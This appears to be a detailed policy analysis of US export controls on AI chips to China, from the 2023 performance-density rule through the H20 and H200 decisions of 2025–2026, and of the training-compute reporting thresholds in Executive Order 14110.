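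The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contradicted itself about the change. In the preamble, it told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate in 3A090 (Topic 21), but the amended entry omits it, and BIS announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The amended entry takes precedence because a preamble only explains a rule and does not change the regulations. The reply to the commenter may have come from an earlier draft, or BIS may have been thinking of 3A991.p, the lower-level entry, which kept its transfer-rate limit.

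### The tiers of the new test

Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies. For a chip designed or marketed for data centres, an exporter to China works through these steps:

1. If TPP is 4,800 or more, the chip falls under paragraph 3A090.a. The exporter needs a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse.
2. If TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more, the chip also falls under 3A090.a, with the same result.
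3. If TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, the chip falls under 3A090.b. The exporter must notify BIS before shipping it.
4. If TPP is 1,600 or more and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92, the chip also falls under 3A090.b.
5. Any other chip is outside 3A090.

For all other chips, such as those in gaming cards, density doesn't matter. The exporter must notify BIS if TPP is 4,800 or more, and 3A090 does not apply below that.

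Kendler advised exporters to determine first whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres. At a briefing on 6 November, published by the trade newsletter WTTL, she said that manufacturers would generally know, but that a chip's technical characteristics could show it was designed for data centres even if nobody marketed it for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave a high-bandwidth connection socket as an example of such a characteristic, and press releases and data sheets as evidence of marketing. Fast links can therefore still affect a chip's status, because they suggest what it was designed for.

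The data-centre criterion keeps the lower limits from applying to consumer products. Consumer graphics chips become faster and denser with each generation, so without an exemption, more of them would be controlled every year as they reached the performance limit of 1,600 and the density limit of 5.92. But the criterion depends partly on the manufacturer's intentions, which are harder to check than a number on a data sheet. BIS asked the public for a more specific definition.

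### What density is for

If BIS had removed the link-speed condition and changed nothing else, a company could have divided the A100's design into three smaller chips, each with a TPP of 1,664 and a third of the area. None would have needed a licence under 3A090, and together they would have matched the A100's peak speed.

Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have covered these smaller chips, but CSET points out that this alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, for example, has a TPP of 2,000.

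The three small chips would have the same density as the A100, 6.04, which is above the limit of 5.92, while the V100's density is only 2.45. A denser chip usually comes from a newer manufacturing process and uses less electricity for each operation, so density is a rough measure of how cheaply a buyer can assemble a given amount of computing power. It takes two and a half V100s to match the peak speed of one A100, and they draw about 750 watts at full load, compared with the A100's 400. Chinese companies could still build clusters of V100s, but they would pay more for electricity and need more space.

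BIS counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind generally used at 16 nanometres and below. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors to the package. According to CSET, Kendler clarified that the whole area of each non-planar logic die counts, including its caches (small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units), but that separate memory stacks do not.

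BIS appears to have used the A100 as its reference point again. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) noted in *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, that the 5.92 limit is just below that chip's performance density.

### The test applied to real chips

The table shows the result for seven chips. Most of the figures come from Goujon and Kleinhans. The performance densities of the H800 and the RTX 4090 are calculated using die areas of about 814 and 609 square millimetres.

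| Chip | TPP | Density | For data centres? | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Yes | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,824 | about 19.4 | Yes | Licence |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Yes | Licence |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Yes | Licence |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Yes | Notification |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Yes | None under 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | about 8.7 | No | Notification |

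Removing the link-speed condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips had a TPP above 4,800. The density threshold also captures them, as officials told reporters it would, according to Export Compliance Daily. Of the chips in the table, only Google's TPU v4 needs a licence because of its density alone.

The new tiers also closed the other easy workaround. Cutting the A100's arithmetic speed by 4 per cent would have exempted it from the 2022 rule, but the same cut now gives a TPP of 4,792 and a density of 5.80, which puts the chip in the notification tier. To take it outside 3A090 altogether, Nvidia would have to cut its TPP by about 52 per cent, to below 2,400.

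The RTX 4090 would need a full licence if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. Because it is a gaming card, the exporter only has to notify BIS. The 2022 rule did not cover the card, so the change was a new restriction on the fastest gaming cards, even though BIS presented the data-centre criterion as an exemption for consumer chips. Nvidia could avoid the restriction by cutting the card's arithmetic speed by a little over 9 per cent, since gaming chips below the 4,800 performance threshold are exempt whatever their density.

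### The notified licence exception

BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a notification procedure for what officials called "gray-zone" chips. It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b and other chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

For a sale to China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship. If they object, the exporter cannot use the exception and must apply for an ordinary licence. The exception does not cover military users or uses.

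BIS expected the new requirements to produce about 3,000 notifications a year but only 200 licence applications. It could learn a good deal from the notifications about who in China was buying chips just below the limits, and it could still stop any sale. The arrangement suited exporters less, because BIS did not publish the criteria it would use. CSET described the procedure as an expedited licence with an unknown standard of review.

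### More countries and the buyer's headquarters

BIS was also concerned about chips reaching Chinese companies through other countries. It cited credible reports that these companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

The chip controls already applied to China and, since January 2023, to Macau. In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the agency later revised to cover the new rule, described these countries as presenting a heightened risk of diversion to China. Some are under US arms embargoes, and BIS presumes it will refuse licences for those, as it does for China. It presumes approval for the rest, so the requirement there mainly gives officials a record of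 who is buying.

That presumption changes if the buyer belongs to a Chinese group. Exporters now need a licence to send a 3A090.a data-centre chip anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. CSET says this was the first time BIS had used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. In CSET's example, BIS would probably approve the export of an H100 to Saudi Arabia if the buyer were a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud, but refuse it if the buyer were a subsidiary of Alibaba.

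The rule's effect in countries outside the list, such as Germany, was less clear. CSET expected BIS to decide case by case whether a Tencent subsidiary there could buy an H100, but according to WTTL's record of the briefing, Kendler announced a presumption of denial for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Either way, the headquarters test applied to buying chips, but a Chinese company could still rent computing time from a foreign cloud provider.

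### A warning sign for foundries

The rule also had to deal with chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, receive a file describing the circuits. CSET explains that they had no technology for calculating TPP or density from such a file, so they relied mainly on what the customer told them.

BIS therefore gave foundries a simpler sign to look for. A foundry has to investigate if a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country orders a product that will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor). If the foundry can't establish that the chip is outside the controls, it may need a licence.

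A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, so a result below 50 billion is safe. In close cases, the foundry can run standard design software on the file. The A100, with 54 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, would raise the flag. The RTX 4090's processor has about 76 billion transistors but would not raise it, because it uses ordinary graphics memory.

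If a package will contain several dies, the foundry counts only the transistors in the dies it makes itself. A designer could in principle exploit this by splitting the order between two foundries and keeping each one's total below 50 billion transistors. Kendler said that BIS was interested in tools that could scan design files and recognise AI chips, which would make the transistor count less important.

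BIS put two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. Foundries then needed a licence before sending them the chips they had designed, whether or not those chips exceeded the technical limits.

### Raimondo's warning and the problem of planning

Raimondo had said in October that the government would update the rules "at least annually". On 2 December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, she warned an audience including chip executives that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would put it under export controls "the very next day".

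BIS could act almost that quickly by sending the company an is-informed letter, though it had not done so for the A800. Raimondo was in effect telling manufacturers that staying within the published limits would not protect a product that defeated the purpose of the controls.

The industry objects that nobody can plan a product around a limit that may move at any time. A company pays to design a chip well before it sells one. Goujon and Kleinhans summed up the government's message to chipmakers as "don't even bother", and wrote that any company aiming for the notification tier would have to calculate the risk that BIS would change the figures after seeing how the industry responded. They reported that AMD had been considering versions of its MI250 and MI300 for China, and that the new rule had cut those plans short.

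Trade groups focused more on competition in their public statements that week. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that overly broad controls imposed by the US alone could "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said American companies would lose profits they could have spent on the next generation of chips.

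When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked for a longer delay before new controls took effect, BIS replied that six months would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile equipment and parts. BIS gave companies 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect, but according to Goujon and Kleinhans, the restrictions on high-performance chips started on 23 October, less than a week after the rule's release.

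The planning objection applies most to a chip that a company designs from scratch for China, which takes years, and less to a cut-down version of an existing chip, such as the A800. Frequent rule updates therefore discourage companies from designing new chips for China more than from modifying existing ones, which is cheaper.

### What a density test gives up

BIS no longer measured how fast data moves into or out of a chip. A data-centre chip needs no licence under 3A090 if its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, however fast its links and memory are.

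Designers can also lower a chip's density by making it larger. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below 3.2. At the H100's density, the same TPP would take about 123 square millimetres. Designers could fill the extra area with cache, which makes a chip more useful without adding to its TPP, or they could start from a large existing chip and disable most of its arithmetic units.

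Extra silicon is expensive, partly because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Goujon and Kleinhans, a wafer holds 66 dies the size of the A100's, and 20 random defects leave 46 good ones, a loss of 30 per cent. The same number of defects would spoil only 3 per cent of the much smaller dies used for an iPhone processor. The density limit therefore makes a permitted chip more expensive to produce, but a manufacturer whose customers have few alternatives may be able to pass on the cost.

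The density thresholds do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If a company divided the A100's design into four parts instead of three, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside 3A090. CSET argues that sellers could not exploit this by putting several small chips on one circuit board, because the regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include the whole board. That reading is safe for several dies in one package but less certain for a board, because BIS described the limits as applying to a single chip. Either way, a customer could buy the chips separately and network them.

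Kendler acknowledged this limitation at the November briefing. The controls restricted individual chips, she said, but buyers could reach the same capabilities "by networking many such chips together". BIS asked companies to propose hardware that would firmly limit the number of chips in a network, and offered to exempt products that included it.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a product could contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among them, but its connection to anything outside would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in tamper-proof hardware, so that a buyer couldn't add more chips. For comparison, each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster could send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers.

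Such a cap would slow large training runs without making all of them impossible. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 256 H100s would take about 14 months to do the arithmetic in the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training. DeepSeek completed that stage in less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

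## The H20 and later chips, and the return of bandwidth limits

Nvidia responded to the October 2023 rule with the H20, a chip for China that stayed just below the new limits on arithmetic speed and density. BIS no longer limited the speed of a chip's links to other chips and had never limited its memory speed, so Nvidia could keep both high. The H20 was slow at training models but good at running finished ones. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it because of its memory and link speeds. The US has changed its policy on chips for China several times since then, and the Chinese government has also restricted purchases of them.

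### A chip built around the 2023 limits

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia used the same large die as for the H100, about 814 square millimetres, and disabled most of the arithmetic units, so the density is about 2.9. The H20's TPP was 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400 and its density was 9 per cent below the limit of 3.2, which kept it outside 3A090.

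| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,824 | about 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | about 19.4 | about 19.4 | about 2.9 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |

This redesign reduced performance far more than the first one. The H800 kept all of the H100's 16-bit speed, while the H20 lost 85 per cent of it. In the simple model used earlier for the H800, the H20 takes nearly six times as long per training step as the H100, while the H800 takes only 19 per cent longer. The 2023 test therefore limited training much more effectively than the one it replaced, although Tencent still appears to have trained a strong model on H20s.

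### Why memory speed matters for running a model

A chip that writes text for a single user has to read all of the model's parameters for every token, so its memory bandwidth matters most. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads them once in 17.5 milliseconds, and the H100 in 20.9. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter for each token, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond.

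A company can serve several users at once because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to everyone's text. Each additional user adds arithmetic but doesn't require the chip to read the parameters again. If the chip reads and calculates at the same time, each token takes roughly as long as the slower of the two.

| Users served together | H20, time per token | H100, time per token |
|---|---|---|
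| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 16 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 128 | 60.5 ms | 20.9 ms |

The H20 is faster in this example until about 44 people use it at once. The calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip must also read for every token and usually can't share between users. Long conversations therefore favour the H20. The H100 has the advantage with long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together and so does much more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

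The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, said the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running models. The H20's memory is faster by almost exactly the same margin, so the figure is best read as its advantage when memory speed is the bottleneck. IFP also argued that running models had become part of developing them, through reinforcement learning and generating training data. A control designed around training speed would not cover this work.

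### The notice of April 2025

IFP wanted BIS to stop pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It argued that the orders probably already violated the control on chips for Chinese supercomputers. It estimated that fewer than 2,700 H20s could share a data centre without reaching the limit, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate sites.

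That estimate depends on which of the H20's processing rates is used. It implies 74 trillion operations per second per chip, which matches the H20's rate for TF32, a format that takes up 32 bits in memory but uses only 19 in the multiplication. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion, about 4,500 H20s would fit under the limit. IFP's claim that DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had probably crossed the limit also depends on using the TF32 rate, because 2,048 H800s stay below 200 petaflops at the ordinary rate. But even at 4,500 chips per site, the pending orders would have filled almost 300 data centres, and companies have good reasons to build fewer and larger ones.

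The government acted on similar grounds. Officials told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company's securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP took this as confirmation that the exports broke the existing control, but the filing mentions only a risk.

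Intel gave its Chinese customers actual numbers. According to The Sun's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which summarises a Financial Times report, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second to dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the main type of working memory.
- 1,100 gigabytes per second over its other inputs and outputs.
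- 1,700 gigabytes per second for both together.

The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the memory limit. Its link bandwidth, at 1,028 GB/s including PCIe, is slightly below the link limit. The memory limit was therefore the main restriction on the H20, and link speed returned to the controls mainly as part of a combined total. Exceeding any one of the limits was enough to restrict a chip, an approach BIS had chosen not to use for China in 2022, so a manufacturer could no longer escape the controls by lowering just one figure.

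BIS had not published these limits. Read literally, Nvidia's filing puts them at the H20's own level, while Intel's account puts them much lower. Nvidia seems to have designed to the lower limits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the 1,400 that Intel gave as the limit.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the published rule. The notice led it to take a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and commitments to suppliers, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips (Nvidia, 2025). Mobile World Live quoted the analyst Richard Windsor, who doubted that Nvidia could sell such a slow chip elsewhere, but Nvidia later sold some of the stock outside China.

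### The reversal, and half of a B300

The ban on H20 sales lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow them again, which Gordon described as part of a truce in the trade war with China. The chip had not changed, so the reversal reflected trade policy rather than a new technical judgement. Fortune (2025) reported that some Chinese customers had received licences, but that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July. The government wanted 15 per cent of the proceeds but had not published a regulation for this payment. In late August Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the new licences, according to Capital Brief, and Nvidia warned that the payment could expose it to lawsuits.

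By then the debate had moved on to a much faster chip. President Trump said on 11 August that he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with "30% to 50%" taken off. Nvidia's candidate was the B30A. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) described it, from press reports, as half of Nvidia's top chip, the B300, with one processor die instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight. Nvidia would reportedly charge about half the price of the B300.

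Halving a chip in this way hardly weakens a cluster, because the buyer can order twice as many. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one of B300s. The B30A would also have the same performance density as the B300. IFP calculated that the B30A exceeded the export limits "by more than 18 times". That figure is based on the lowest TPP limit, 1,600, and implies a TPP of about 30,000, roughly six times the main limit of 4,800.

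IFP's larger argument was that selling B30As to China would shrink the US lead in total computing power. If the US banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, American companies would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones. If Nvidia sold enough B30As to match China's share of its revenue before 2022, the ratio would drop to about 4. In the most extreme case, Chinese companies would acquire slightly more than American ones.

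These ratios are sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production, which is small. The ratio of 31 is the American share of production, equivalent to about 5.2 million B300 chips, divided by an estimated 167,000 for Chinese manufacturers. If China made twice as many, the ratio would halve. Smuggling has a larger effect in IFP's scenarios, where losing 4 per cent of American production reduces the ratio from 31 to between 11 and 12.

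### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

The administration settled on an older chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and 1.2 times its memory speed.

BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the published rules as a condition for more lenient review. Officials now judge each application individually, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS still presumes denial for chips above either figure, and exporters still need a licence for the same chips as before.

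Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X is much closer, at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, and BIS apparently set the limits just above that chip. The B30A would meet the memory bandwidth limit but exceed the TPP limit.

The rule also clarifies some points about link speed that the 2022 rule left open. Interconnect bandwidth now explicitly includes the connection to the main processor and excludes links to other chips in the same package, so the fast link between the two dies of Biren's BR100 would not have counted. But BIS only requires applicants to report interconnect bandwidth and sets no limit on it. If a chip reaches part of its memory over its interconnect, the applicant can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, so in principle the chip's total bandwidth could exceed 6,500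 and it could still qualify. The combined limit that Intel described would have prevented this.

Other conditions make it hard to design a chip for the Chinese market alone:

- The policy is meant for chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.
- The total TPP of a model's exports to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that model to customers in the United States. For a chip with no American sales, half is zero.
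- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, so officials no longer depend entirely on the manufacturer's data sheet.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

The fee was a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, it applies to chips in two narrow ranges. The first, which includes the H200, covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. A chip slightly slower than the H200 could avoid the tariff and still qualify for case-by-case review, but only if American customers were also buying it.

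The table compares what each version of the controls measured for a data-centre chip. Speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Version | Arithmetic (TPP or equivalent) | Links | Density | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | 4,800, together with links | 600 | Not measured | Excluded |
| October 2023 rule | 4,800, or from 1,600 with density | Not limited | 1.6 to 5.92, by tier | Not measured |
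| April 2025 notices, as Intel described them | Not measured | 1,100, or 1,700 with memory | Not measured | 1,400, or 1,700 with links |
| January 2026 review policy | Below 21,000 | Reported, not limited | Not measured | Below 6,500 |

### Whether sales keep Chinese companies dependent

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers will lose the revenue they need to catch up. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

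IFP replied that Huawei's problem was manufacturing, not a lack of customers. Analysts expected its 2025 output to equal 1 to 4 per cent of American production. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei. IFP also expected Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips by restricting foreign ones. Chinese regulators had by then banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D.

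Events in 2026 supported the second point. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the delay came from the American side, because in February Nvidia had not accepted the government's proposed conditions for checking customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

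China had its own licensing system for imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first H200s. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. This conflicted with the January US rule, which offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau and presumes denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, but US export law treats it as part of China, so chips sent there could satisfy both governments.

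The argument from dependence assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. IFP was less accurate about how long the Chinese restrictions would last. It had expected them to be brief or to shrink, because domestic factories could not meet demand. Beijing relaxed them for some H200s, but it was still refusing most deliveries more than a year after the first bans.

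### The position in December 2026

Nvidia is no longer shipping H200s to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story.

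The January review policy appears to remain in force, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list it among the changes in the latest BIS rule, which took effect on 19 November. That rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, which BIS did not restrict in 2023. It also extends the chip licensing requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

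Some members of Congress want to tighten the controls by statute. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Supporters of the proposed Chip Security Act want chips to include a way to verify their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect.

The November rule applies when an exporter knows that chips covered by 3A090 will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count together, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need almost five months for the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training. Splitting a large chip into small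 ones does not help a customer stay under the limit, because BIS adds up their performance. The rule limits total computing speed but not how long the customer uses it.

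## From limits on chips to thresholds on training compute

Every version of 3A090 has limited how fast a chip can compute. Laws on AI models instead use training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model. The United States first attached legal duties to training compute in October 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have since done the same. Some of the people and ideas behind the chip controls also shaped these laws, but the evidence that the laws derive from the chip controls is weaker than one might expect from their similar vocabulary.

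### Converting a speed into a total

Writers on AI often use almost the same abbreviation for both quantities: FLOPS for floating-point operations per second, and FLOP for a number of operations. They differ in the way a car's speed differs from the distance it has travelled. To get from one to the other, multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

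An A100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak completes about 9.7 × 10^20 operations in 90 days. A developer therefore needs about 103,000 A100s to reach 10^26 operations in that time. The table gives the same calculation for other chips and for the totals in the laws.

| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillion per second) | Chips for 10^23 | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 103 | 10,300 | 103,000 |
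| H100 | 989 | 33 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| H20 | 148 | 217 | 21,700 | 217,000 |

The 40 per cent is an assumption, though DeepSeek's engineers measured something close to it on their H800s. At 30 per cent, 10^26 operations would take about 43,300 H100s, and at 50 per cent about 26,000. At 40 per cent, they would take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

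A developer can also estimate the total without knowing anything about the hardware. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. That gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The hardware method gives 3.7 × 10^24 for the DeepSeek-V3 run, using 2.664 million chip-hours at 39 per cent of peak. The parameter-based estimate is lower because it leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with the ones before it.

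A manufacturer fixes a chip's speed when it designs the chip, so an exporter can look it up before the sale, and a law based on speed can work through the seller. Nobody can know the total compute of a training run until the developer has decided how many chips to use and for how long, and even then usually only the developer has the records. A law based on training compute therefore needs the developer, or perhaps its cloud provider, to report it.

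### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the first of these measures, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

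Nobody could check a planned model against that definition before training it. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions, and provided thresholds to use until it did. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, about a third of the operations used to train GPT-3.

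A developer above the threshold had to tell the government:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were secured;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.

The order did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model. It was aimed at models that did not yet exist or had only begun to appear. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25 operations each, a tenth of the general threshold.

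The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyber attacks.

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports from developers. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so none of its thresholds applies today.

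### The order's cluster test and the 2022 rule

The cluster test is the part of the order most like the 2022 chip rule, because both required high arithmetic speed and fast links. It covered a set of machines in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI and network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second.

The order's test also has something in common with the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer, because both rate a whole installation in one place.

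| | 2022 chip test | 2022 supercomputer definition | 2023 cluster test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | One chip | A system within 41,600 cubic feet | Machines in one data centre |
| Arithmetic | 4,800 bits × TOPS | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 | 10^20 operations per second |
| Bit length | Multiplied by the speed | Fixed at 64 or 32 | Not considered |
| Links | 600 gigabytes per second | No speed given | Over 100 gigabits per second |
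| H100s needed | 1 | 1,493 (at 64 bits) | About 101,000 at 16 bits |
| Consequence | Export licence | Export licence, if the exporter knows | Report to the government |

The order's 100 gigabits per second is 12.5 gigabytes per second, one twenty-fourth of the 2022 limit counted in one direction. But the 2022 limit mostly applied to links within a server, while the order referred to the slower network between machines. A standard H100 server has 400 gigabits per second of network capacity for each chip, so any modern training cluster would easily have met the order's condition. The condition was presumably meant to exclude data centres full of ordinary servers. Nvidia's cuts to the A800 and H800 would not have changed whether a cluster met it, because they did not affect the network between machines.

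Only the 2022 chip rule adjusts for bit length. The order counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A company could use the 16-bit rate to argue that it took about 101,000 H100s to reach the limit, while an official who used the 8-bit rate would say about 50,500. The A100 also has a 4-bit mode, so its count ranges from 320,500 chips at the 16-bit rate to 80,100 at the 4-bit rate. The words "for training AI" probably rule out the 4-bit rate, since developers did not train large models that way in 2023, but either of the other two rates could still apply.

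Leaving out bit length makes more sense for the 10^26 threshold than for a limit on peak speed, because peak speed changes with the number format. The number of operations in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic still has to do about as many. If the total were weighted by bit length, DeepSeek could have nearly halved its count by using 8-bit numbers to train a model of the same size on the same text.

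For cloud customers, the order combined these thresholds. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met both the speed and the link conditions. That left a gap much like the one in 3A090. A cluster of 50,000 H100s stays just below 10^20 operations per second even at the 8-bit rate, but at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, it passes 10^26 operations in about two months. A foreign customer could have trained a model above the threshold on such a cluster, and the cloud provider would not have had to report it under the interim definition. American developers could not use this gap because the model and cluster thresholds applied to them separately.

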